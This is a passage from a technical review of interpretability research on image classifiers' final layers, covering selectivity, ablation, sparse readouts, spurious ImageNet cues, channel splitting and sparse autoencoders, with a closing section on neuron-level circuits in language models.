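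Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing highly selective channels lowers overall accuracy less than removing other channels, but found that it lowers accuracy more for the worst-affected class. The two studies' results are therefore consistent, and the studies differ mainly in what they average over.

Concept labels also helped to predict which class would be damaged most by removing a channel. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three AlexNets to predict this class from the channel's IoU with each Network Dissection concept. On two other AlexNets, it correctly predicted the most damaged of the 365 classes for 38.7% of the channels, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. This is some of the best evidence that the labels carry some information about what the channels do in the network, though the predictions were wrong for most channels.

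Taking the largest loss among hundreds of classes exaggerates a channel's importance, since some class will have a few more images misclassified by chance. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by randomly rotating a layer, removing one of the new directions, and rotating the rest back. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last stage of ResNet-18, removing a channel did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

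The ResNet-18 result is the closest to a final layer. However, Zhou and colleagues describe removing a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero. In a residual block, that would remove the filter's contribution but leave the value from the skip connection. That leftover value probably matters little in the last block of ResNet-18, where Longon found that the block's own output mostly determines what each channel responds to.

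### Four channels for ski resorts

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) looked for the units most important for recognizing each scene among the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal most impaired recognition of the scene matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues ranked the units without using these concept labels, so the labels' close fit to the scene is not an artifact of the ranking.

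They measured class accuracy by asking the network to separate ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so guessing gives 50%. Removing the four units reduced this accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing larger groups gave these results:

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
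| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network relies mostly on the 20 units to recognise ski resorts, and it can recognise most other scenes without them. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class left its accuracy at 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on separate ones, so the result can't be explained by choosing units to fit the test images.

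Units important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none. We would expect this if the network recognizes scenes by things that many of them share, such as trees and snow. This pattern also explains how a clear concept detector can have low class selectivity.

Neither finding contradicts Morcos and colleagues, who asked whether selectivity predicts average damage. But 20 units are still a group, and the ski resort result supports a code spread over a few channels at least as well as one channel per concept. The drop in ski resort accuracy also doesn't show that the snow unit contributes only information about snow. Testing that would require removing the unit and comparing the effect on pictures of the same scene with and without snow. VGG-16, like AlexNet, also has three more layers of weights after the layer containing these units.

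### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a channel shows whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn such a channel. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise this objection to all the ablation studies, including Morcos's own, in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They add that a network may store the same information in several channels, so removing one can have little effect even if the information is essential.

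They put the selectivity index into the training objective instead:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average index of the channels in each convolutional layer, averaged again over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at every setting, using ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and ResNet-20 and a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The penalty had these effects:

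| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18 | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet-20 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG-16 | By a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | By a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

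Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting. A mild reward lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by 5 points, and a strong one lowered ResNet-18's to about 25%. In ResNet-20 the reward also left many channels permanently at zero, but accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos used a version of the ReLU that prevents this. They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

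The gain of 2 points comes from applying the penalty to the whole network, and the benefit is much weaker in the last layers, which concern us here. When Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty only to the last three layers, ResNet-18 gained less than half a point, and only within a narrow range of penalty strengths, while ResNet-20 became less accurate. Rewarding selectivity in those layers still did harm. They infer that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

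The penalty may have lowered the selectivity index without changing the evidence available to the readout. Suppose a channel averages 0.2 for cats and 0 for everything else, which gives an index of 1. Adding a constant 10 to its activity lowers the index to $0.2/20.2\approx0.01$, but the readout can cancel the constant with its bias and recover the same evidence. A network could also stay selective along directions that don't line up with individual channels, which the penalty doesn't measure.

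Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. First, they compared penalised and ordinary networks using a measure that ignores rotations and added constants, and found that the networks still differed. Second, they searched each layer for the directions with the highest selectivity, after subtracting each direction's minimum value. They generally recovered less selectivity when the penalty was stronger, but in the last two convolutional layers of both ResNets they recovered about the same amount at every strength. Near the readout, the penalty may therefore have moved class information off the channels, or masked it with constant activity, without removing it.

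### Parts and textures that classes share

Like precision, the index takes classes as its standard, so a clean detector can score low if several classes share what it detects. Suppose a channel detects some feature perfectly, and the feature is equally common in $m$ of a dataset's $C$ classes and absent from the rest. Its index is then

$$SI=\frac{C-m}{C+m-2}.$$

Some invented detectors would score as follows:

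| What activates the channel | Classes that contain it | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Wheels, on cars and trucks | 2 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Cat faces and car fronts | 2 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Fur, on cats, dogs, deer and horses | 4 of 10 | 0.50 |
| A texture found in half of ImageNet's classes | 500 of 1,000 | 0.33 |

The wheel channel and the cat-and-car channel get the same score, although only the second is polysemantic. The fur channel scores lower than both, though a person could easily name it. When the penalty lowered ResNet-18's selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy improved, the network may have replaced some class detectors with detectors for shared parts, which could make its channels easier to understand. This is a guess, because Leavitt and Morcos did not measure parts or textures.

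But it can't explain the most extreme networks. A channel that responded equally to nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and never to the tenth would still have an index of 0.06. ResNet-20 kept most of its accuracy with an average index of about 0.01, so most of its channels can't have cleanly detected anything that some classes have and others lack, unless constant background activity lowered their index.

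### A readout that uses about 20 channels per class

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left ResNet-50's final channels as they were and trained a new readout that uses only a few of them for each class. They rescaled the channel averages to a common mean and variance, then fitted the weights $\beta$ with an added penalty known as the elastic net:

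$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\rho}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2+\rho\sum_j|\beta_j|\right).$$

The squared term keeps the weights small, and the absolute-value term pushes many of them to exactly zero. Increasing $\lambda$ removes more channels. Wong and colleagues fitted a series of readouts and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best.

With a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, they needed only about 20 to 30 channels per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. They also tested what happens if each class keeps only its ten largest weights, or only the rest:

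| ResNet-50 | Readout | All weights | Ten largest per class | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Standard | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Robust | Sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

The first row shows that the ordinary readout duplicates much of its evidence, since it reaches 58.5% accuracy with only ten channels per class and almost as much without those ten. Inspecting only the ten largest weights would therefore miss much of what the network uses. In the sparse version, the ten channels account for nearly all of what the network uses.

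A small group of channels in the final layer contains enough information to identify each class, although the trained network also uses channels outside that group. No single channel stands for a class, but the evidence for a class doesn't have to come from hundreds of channels. With 20 to 30 channels for each of 1,000 classes, the average channel is used for 10 to 15 classes. We would expect this if channels stood for parts, colours and textures, but polysemantic channels could be used for that many classes too. To test whether this sparsity depends on the channels, one could rotate the layer at random and fit the same kind of readout. If the rotated directions needed many more weights for the same accuracy, that would be further evidence that the channels are special.

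### Can people follow the sparse readout?

Wong and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to predict which images a network would score highest. The network was a robust ResNet-50, which has clearer feature visualisations, with a sparse readout that used about 39 channels per class and had 57.7% accuracy. For each of 100 classes, workers saw visualisations of five channels with substantial weights, and the weights themselves, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs matched best. The correct answer was the photograph the network gave the highest probability for that class.

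The workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse readout and 35.6% with the ordinary one, which is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They also did better with the sparse readout when the correct photograph came from a different class (57.3% against 30.6%), so they weren't just guessing the hidden class and looking for an example of it.

The two readouts use the same 2,048 channels, so the channels themselves did not become clearer. A person learns much more about a class score from seeing five of 39 channels than from seeing five of a much larger number. The result suggests that a final layer is hard to understand partly because of how many channels feed each score, and not only because of what each channel responds to.

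The sparse readout also made errors easier to trace. For over 30% of the images it misclassified, setting one channel to zero corrected the answer. Wong and colleagues then showed workers such images with a visualisation of the top channel for the wrong class, without naming any classes. The workers saw that channel's pattern in the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random channel. In 60.1% of cases, they thought it matched the image better than the pattern of the top channel for the correct class. Many of the mistakes therefore came from a channel responding to something visible in the image.

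### Finding misleading cues in ImageNet

A large weight on a channel that responds to an object's surroundings may reveal that the network is relying on the wrong thing. To look for such cues, Wong and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a final channel in a standard ResNet-50. Workers saw the three images from each class that activated the channel most, and said whether all six shared a pattern and whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. Using two classes helps isolate the pattern, because photographs of one class have many things in common. The workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse readout than for the ordinary one.

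Some of these patterns led to successful predictions. Workers had judged chain-link fences to be part of the surroundings for "ballplayer", and water for "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues edited fences and water into photographs of other things, the sparse classifier changed its answers to "ballplayer" and "snorkel". Unlike ablation, these edits test the visual pattern directly, but the published examples are a selection.

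Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, made a larger search with the final channels of a robust ResNet-50. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it only tends to appear with it, such as fingers in photographs of band aids. To choose which channels to examine for class $i$, they averaged each channel over the training images that the network assigned to that class and multiplied the result by the readout weight:

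$$\text{importance}_{i,k}=w_{i,k}\times(\text{average of }\bar a_k\text{ over images predicted as }i).$$

This is the channel's average contribution to the class score, so a channel that responds strongly but has no weight drops out. The procedure then had four steps:

1. They selected 232 ImageNet classes, including those on which several models did best and worst, and took the five most important channels for each. This gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a channel.
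2. For each pair, they showed workers the five images from the predicted class that activated the channel most, with heat maps, and versions of the images altered to activate it more.
3. Five workers judged whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority decided whether it was core or spurious.
4. They applied each label to the 65 training images of the class with the highest activation, and used the channel's map to mark where the feature was.

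The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs (14%) spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes (40%) had at least one spurious pair. These shares may not hold for all of ImageNet, since Singla and Feizi deliberately included classes with extreme accuracy. In a second study, workers compared the five most activating of the 65 images with the five least activating and found that the maps highlighted the same thing in both sets for 95% of the pairs.

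That high figure extends the labels well beyond the images people first saw, but it covers only the top 5% of one class's roughly 1,300 training images. If a channel responded to both cat faces and car fronts, workers judging a class of car would see only car fronts, and the channel would pass easily. The labels describe what a channel contributes to one class, which is enough to find misleading cues even if the channel means something else in another class.

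Singla and Feizi used the marked regions to test other networks, including a standard ResNet-50. They added noise to either the core or the spurious regions and measured how much accuracy fell. For drakes, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell by more than 40% with noise in any of the spurious regions, but by less than 5% with noise in any of the core regions. Across all classes, the ResNet-50 and three other standard models were not significantly more sensitive to the core regions than to the spurious ones. Because the noise changes the image rather than a channel, the test shows that a standard ResNet-50 depends on these cues, but not which of its own channels carry them.

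## Finding better units than the channels

A sparse readout shortens the list of channels behind a class score but leaves the channels unchanged. If a channel responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, a person still has to work out which one it responded to in a given image. Some researchers try to split a mixed channel into parts with one meaning each. Others look for new directions in the layer instead.

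### Splitting a channel by the activity around it

A channel may respond equally to apples and sports fields, but most other channels in its layer will respond differently to the two. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, used these differences to split channels in Inception V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet. They chose an ImageNet-trained network and a layer near its end that has 2,048 channels, as ResNet-50's final layer does. Their method has four steps:

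1. Average every channel over positions, so that each image becomes a list of 2,048 numbers, and take the 100 images that most activate the channel of interest.
2. Merge images with similar lists into groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. This fixes the number of groups.
3. Sort the images again into that number of groups with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest group centre. Drop outliers, and discard groups with fewer than five images.
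4. Average the lists in each group and scale the result to length 1. This gives one new direction per group.

Channel 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and, in three images, net-like patterns. Three images were too few to keep, so the method returned one direction for apples and one for sports. Channel 16 responded to elliptical shapes, and the method did not split it. Channel 1 responded to underwater scenes. A low threshold separated scuba divers from coral, and a higher one kept them together. Most of the channels that O'Mahony and colleagues analysed were polysemantic to some degree, but channel 1 shows that the threshold partly determines how many meanings a channel has.

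Eight people, three of them experts, answered ten questions about directions found from the first eight channels. They always spotted the image that came from a different direction, and they agreed with 97% of the proposed labels. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small and did not include the original channels, so there is no baseline score for comparison.

O'Mahony and colleagues also found that the images in a group project much more strongly onto their new direction than onto the original channel's axis. That result was guaranteed. If $\phi_i$ is the list for image $i$ and $v$ is any direction of length 1, the average projection of $n$ images is

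$$\frac1n\sum_i v\cdot\phi_i = v\cdot\bar\phi,$$

which is largest when $v$ points along the group's mean $\bar\phi$, and that is how they chose it.

### Splitting a channel by what drives it

The rest of the layer also responds to things that the channel of interest does not. For example, one channel in a ResNet responds to vegetation on the horizon, and its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats. Grouping these images by the whole layer's activity can separate the aeroplanes from the boats, although the channel responds to neither.

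*PURE* avoids this by grouping images according to which channels in the previous layer drove the response. For each of a channel's 100 top images, it calculates how much every earlier channel $i$ contributed to the activation $a_k$:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial A_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the earlier channel's activation and the derivative measures how strongly $a_k$ depends on it. For a simple weighted sum, this is the weight times the activation. The method then sorts the lists of contributions into groups with k-means and treats each group as a "virtual" channel. To decide which virtual channel a new image belongs to, it finds the nearest group centre.

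An invented channel with three inputs shows why this can work. Its weights are 1 for digits, 1 for florets and 0.5 for edges. An image of a clock produces activations of 2, 0 and 1 on these inputs, and an image of a cauliflower produces 0, 2 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of (2, 0, 0.5) for the clock and (0, 2, 0.5) for the cauliflower. Both add up to 2.5, so the channel's value doesn't distinguish them, but the cosine between the two lists of contributions is only 0.06.

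Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the layer before the readout in ImageNet-trained ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In ResNet-50, PURE split one channel into a unit for lipsticks and a unit for boars. Other channels, such as one for lines and one for coral, needed no splitting. To measure the improvement, they cropped each top image to the part that activated the channel and used CLIP to compare the crops. In a good split, crops are similar within each group and different between groups.

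Splitting almost any set of images into two groups by similarity makes each group more uniform, so the useful comparison is with another method that makes the same number of groups. PURE's groups were better separated than those from O'Mahony and colleagues' approach, and almost as well separated as groups made by using DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, to compare the crops directly. PURE's advantage over O'Mahony and colleagues' approach held for two to five groups and in all the ResNets tested. However, the separation was measured with CLIP rather than judged by people. The method also describes only the top 100 images, which Oikarinen and Weng found account for very little of a final channel's effect in ResNet-50.

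### Building the split into the network

A virtual channel is a way of sorting images, so the network contains no corresponding unit that a researcher could visualise or switch off. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead rewrote an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 so that each meaning has a real channel in the layer before the readout.

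Their method first finds channels that contribute a substantial share of the score for two or more classes. Such a channel might detect something the classes share, as dog breeds share fur. To check, the method averages the contributions from the previous layer over each class's training images and compares the two averages. If their cosine similarity is below 0.5, it counts the channel as polysemantic.

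It then replaces the channel with three new ones:

- One keeps all the incoming weights except those that mainly serve the second class.
- Another keeps all except those that mainly serve the first class.
- A residual channel keeps only the weights that serve neither class in particular.

The new channels contain the shared weights twice, so the network adds the two class-specific channels and subtracts the residual. In the clock and cauliflower example, this gives:

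| Image | Original channel | Without florets | Without digits | Residual (edges only) | Sum of the two minus the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Cauliflower | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The recombined value always equals the original one, so the network's class scores don't change at all.

The example comes from a real channel, number 1660, which contributes to the classes "digital clock" and "cauliflower". After the split, one new channel responded to validation images of clocks about as strongly as the original had and barely responded to cauliflowers. The other did the reverse. Across all channels that Hesse and colleagues counted as polysemantic, the two new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation for their own class, and −9% and −21% for the other class. The residual channels were close to zero.

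This is good evidence that the two responses have separate causes in the previous layer, and that this holds for new photographs. But the test used the same two classes that defined the split, so it can't show whether everything else that activates the channel fits into one of the two parts. The definition of polysemanticity is also open to question, because a channel for wheels might detect bicycle wheels and lorry wheels through different earlier channels, and the method could then split a concept that people regard as one. Channel 1660 has a cosine of 0.47, just below the chosen limit.

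Like PURE, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups the contributions without class labels, but its clustering method also chooses the number of groups. It then divides each incoming weight among the new units. If an earlier channel clearly contributes more to one group than to the others, that group's unit gets the whole weight. Otherwise, the units share it equally. In the invented example, each part would get half of the edge weight, so a clock would give 2.25 and 0.25, which again add up to 2.5 without a residual channel.

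Channels in CLIP's ResNets can be split another way, because these networks end in attention pooling instead of a plain average. Several attention heads weight the image positions differently, and the output combines their results. A channel's contribution to the output is therefore a sum of one part per head. In 2025, researchers found that some of these parts were narrower than the whole channel. For example, one part of a butterfly channel responded to clothing with butterflies on it. Keeping the top 20% of channel-head pairs and replacing the others with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 5%, compared with about 25% when the same was done with whole channels. An ordinary ResNet-50 weights all positions equally and has no attention heads, so its channels can't be split this way.

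### New directions for the whole layer

Splitting channels one at a time can't reunite a concept that is spread over many of them. It may even make the list of units more repetitive, since parts of different channels can stand for the same thing, as Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge. The alternative is to describe the whole layer at once, as a sum of learned directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$:

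$$\bar a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Methods differ in what they require of the directions. Principal component analysis makes them orthogonal and orders them by how much of the variation in activity each explains. It can't return more directions than there are channels or recover concepts whose directions overlap, such as those in the earlier wheel, fur and water example.

Neuhaus and colleagues proposed a version for single classes in 2023, as part of a search for misleading cues in ImageNet. Instead of the channel averages, it uses their contributions to the score of class $c$, $z_k = w_{c,k}\bar a_k$. If $v_l$ are the principal components of $z$ over the training images of that class and $\bar z$ is the mean, then

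$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k \bar z_k + \sum_l \Big(\sum_k v_{l,k}\Big)\,\big((z-\bar z)\cdot v_l\big).$$

Each component therefore adds a definite amount to the class score, and the amounts add up exactly if we keep all the components. The disadvantage is that each class has its own set of components, so "grass" may be a different direction in one class than in another.

Non-negative matrix factorisation allows the directions to overlap but forbids negative numbers. It writes the activity for $N$ images, an $N\times2048$ matrix $A$, as a product $UV$. The rows of $V$ are the directions, and $U$ holds the amount of each direction in each image. This factorisation suits a final layer that follows a ReLU, because $A$ then has no negative entries. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this kind of factorisation to image classifiers.

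However, the factorisation may have many solutions. In the wheel, fur and water example, the three concept directions reproduce the activity perfectly, but so do the three channels, with $U=A$. Choosing the concepts over the channels requires a further criterion, and sparse autoencoders favour solutions in which each image uses few directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activity $a$ of a layer in another network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give its standard form:

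$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(a-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat a = b_d+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,d_i.$$

The encoder weights $W_e$ and biases $b_e$ turn the activity into $m$ strengths, which the ReLU keeps from being negative. The decoder multiplies each direction $d_i$ by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant $b_d$. The autoencoder usually has several times as many directions as there are channels, so that superposed features can have separate directions. People call each direction a feature of the autoencoder, whether or not it stands for anything.

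Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$L=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

with every $d_i$ kept at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

In the wheel example, an image of a wheel produces the activity (1, 1, 0). The penalty for describing it is 1 + 1 = 2 with the two channels but only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ with one direction along (1, 1, 0), so the penalty favours the concept. However, the penalty is lower for shorter descriptions, and these don't always match human concepts. An image with both wheel and fur produces (2, 1, 1), for which the penalty is 2.83 with the two concept directions and 2.45 with a single direction along (2, 1, 1). If wheels and fur often appear together and the autoencoder has an unused direction, it can lower its loss by learning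 "wheel with fur" as one unit.

The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a single feature is present with strength $s$ and the autoencoder assigns it strength $f$, the loss is $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=s-\lambda/2$ instead of $f=s$. Some autoencoders therefore drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each input.

In a residual network's final layer, we can work out exactly what each feature does. The readout is linear, so if $w_c$ is the list of weights for class $c$,

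$$S_c=b_c+w_c\cdot b_d+\sum_i f_i\,(w_c\cdot d_i)+w_c\cdot(\bar a-\hat a).$$

Each feature has its own readout weight, $w_c\cdot d_i$. The last term is the part of the score that the autoencoder doesn't explain. A researcher can check for every image whether this term is large enough to change the answer.

### What autoencoders have found in image networks

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automatic measure of interpretability to compare the units of a trained network with directions found by a sparse autoencoder and by k-means. It reports that the autoencoder's directions scored higher than the units, and that the k-means directions scored higher still. So other directions can be easier to interpret than single units, but finding them doesn't necessarily require a sparse autoencoder.

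The clearest examples come from early layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as channels. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in these layers leave gaps at some angles. Tests with artificial curves showed that some of the autoencoders' features responded at the missing angles, so the network represented those curves even though no single channel did.

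Gorton also examined a channel that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each angle and one for both. A stronger penalty weakened the feature for both angles and strengthened the other two, which suggests that the combined feature was a failure of the autoencoder rather than something the network uses. For each layer, Gorton compared one feature with the channel most similar to it, using images from ten levels of activation, not just the strongest. Across that range, the features were easier to describe than the channels. But Gorton chose these examples and doesn't claim to have shown how common they are. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) likewise names automated interpretation as a next step towards understanding the whole network.

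Few studies have applied the method to the end of a residual classifier. *SALVE* (2025) trains an autoencoder on the 512 channel averages of ResNet-18, which are the inputs to the readout. Good reconstruction shows that the learned features keep the layer's information, but it doesn't show that they are better units than the channels, which already contain all of that information. Showing that would require running the same interpretability test on both.

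In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied the final stage of a ConvNeXt trained to recognise types of aircraft. Several autoencoder features matched recognisable structures, and Sharma tested some of them by blurring parts of the image and suppressing the features. Others remained polysemantic, and their locations in the image were coarse. Doing better than the channels would show little here, because Godfrey and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's channels matched concepts less often than random directions did.

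Bağcı and colleagues made a broader comparison that includes the original units. They used DINOv2, whose 768 units per position they replaced with eight times as many wherever the method allowed it. One measure was how similar a unit's top images are, according to the model's own representation. Another was how well a single concept predicts a unit's activity over the whole dataset, including weak responses. They also replaced the original activity with each method's reconstruction and measured ImageNet accuracy:

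| Units | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Principal components | 33.0 | 14.5 | 81.8% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| Autoencoder keeping the $k$ largest strengths | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
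| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The better autoencoders clearly improve on the original units, but the basic one does not. The top images for its units are less alike than those for the original units, and it lowers accuracy by almost 7 points. It also reproduces only 48% of the variance in the activity, so better settings might help. Factorisation does about as well as some autoencoders on readability, and a panel of vision-language models ranked its units first for coherence, ahead of DUNE.

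These gains may be larger than they would be in a ResNet-50. The 768 DINOv2 units are the output of a linear step with no nonlinearity directly after it, whereas the channels of ResNet-50's final layer have just passed through a ReLU. If the ReLU makes channels better concept detectors, as Godfrey and colleagues' experiment suggests, the original units would start from a higher score in ResNet-50. DUNE also has the advantage of being tested by its inventors.

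### Can we trust the learned features?

A learned feature may have a convincing set of top images yet reveal little about what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a separate language model write an explanation for each feature, then measured how well the explanation identified the words that activated it. In many settings, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's representation with new random noise every time the word appeared.

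A random network still passes on some structure from its input, so the autoencoder may be describing that structure correctly. Heap and colleagues found signs of this in the later layers, where the random models' features mostly still responded to one or a few words. The trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words there, which suggests more abstract meanings. A high score can therefore be accurate for both kinds of network without showing that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely testing random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

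The same test would be easy to run on an image classifier. It's needed, since Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that even the channels of an untrained ResNet-50 had machine scores above chance, apparently because of colour. An autoencoder trained on that network would probably find directions for colours too.

Even if the layer contains superposed features, the autoencoder may not recover them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, using a simplified setting without biases or a sparsity penalty. In one example, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The layer therefore holds only 0.5 and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the best autoencoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the strongest feature look weaker than the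 first.

They prove that recovery is exact when features are so rare that almost no two occur together. For other cases, they suggest giving less weight in the loss to the most polysemantic dimensions, and they report that this makes the features more interpretable. The proofs assume that any overlap between features is negative, as when they point in opposite directions. Features in ResNet-50's final layer can only overlap positively, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly. The rarity condition is also hard to meet in photographs, since a street scene contains wheels, windows and people together.

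Learned features can also differ between runs on the same data, because training starts from random values. Bağcı and colleagues matched the directions from repeated runs and measured their similarity. Principal components were identical every time. DUNE's units averaged about 92% similarity, and the best autoencoder, which was designed for stability, averaged about 87%. Researchers should be cautious about treating a feature that appears in only one run as something the network uses.

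Stability doesn't guarantee that a feature has one meaning, however, and the features that matter most may be the worst in this respect. Zhang and Wang measured dominance, the share of the total strength that a feature accounts for on an input $x$:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}.$$

In hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models, each with thousands of features, the ten features that fired most often made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation strength. The most dominant features were harder to interpret than the rest, and more of them pointed in nearly the same direction as another feature. An average over all features does not show this, because thousands of rare, clear features outweigh a few common, muddled ones. Sparser autoencoders also tended to have more dominant features, so increasing the sparsity penalty may concentrate activity in a few broad features instead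 of dividing it into finer ones. Zhang and Wang recommend weighting each feature by its dominance when evaluating the whole set.

In a final layer, a feature's average contribution to class scores, $f_i\,(w_c\cdot d_i)$, would be a better weight than dominance, because a strong feature with no readout weight doesn't affect the scores.

A list of separate features can also leave out how they relate to one another. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a dictionary would return rock, paper and scissors as three directions without showing that they form a triangle. The curve detectors are a visual example, because their angles form a continuous circle that an autoencoder has to divide into separate features. More features would divide the circle more finely, but no number is obviously correct.

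Finally, the name of a feature can be wrong even if the feature is sound. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained autoencoders on the image encoders of two vision-language models. To explain a feature, they gave the model a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the encoder's activity, and asked the model what it saw, instead of collecting the images that activate the feature most (its top images). This helped with features for backgrounds. One method based on top images had named a feature "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while with the blank image the model described intertwining branches with berries. For 125 of the 300 features on which the two methods differed most, the explanation from top images with heat maps named an animal instead of the background.

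Ferrando and colleagues generated images from each description and measured whether those images activated the feature. The blank-image descriptions were less accurate overall than descriptions from top images, and combining the two methods worked best. A ResNet classifier can't produce descriptions, but the same kind of intervention is possible. Adding a direction $d$ to its channel averages changes the score of each class $c$ by exactly $w_c\cdot d$, so the classes whose scores rise most can help check the feature's name.

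### Language models and the case for keeping the original units

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because they believed that single neurons in language models were too mixed to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked how many units the language model Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is".

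They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. Let $m$ be the average preference for the correct verb form. The faithfulness of a set of units $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A value of 1 means that the kept units reproduce the whole preference. They also checked the reverse, whether the preference disappears when they remove only those units.

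About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, about as few as with autoencoder features. A transformer's feed-forward layer computes activations with a nonlinearity and then mixes them linearly to produce its output. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers usually counted units in the output. Counting them in the activations made the sets of units needed about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues found similar results in two Gemma models.

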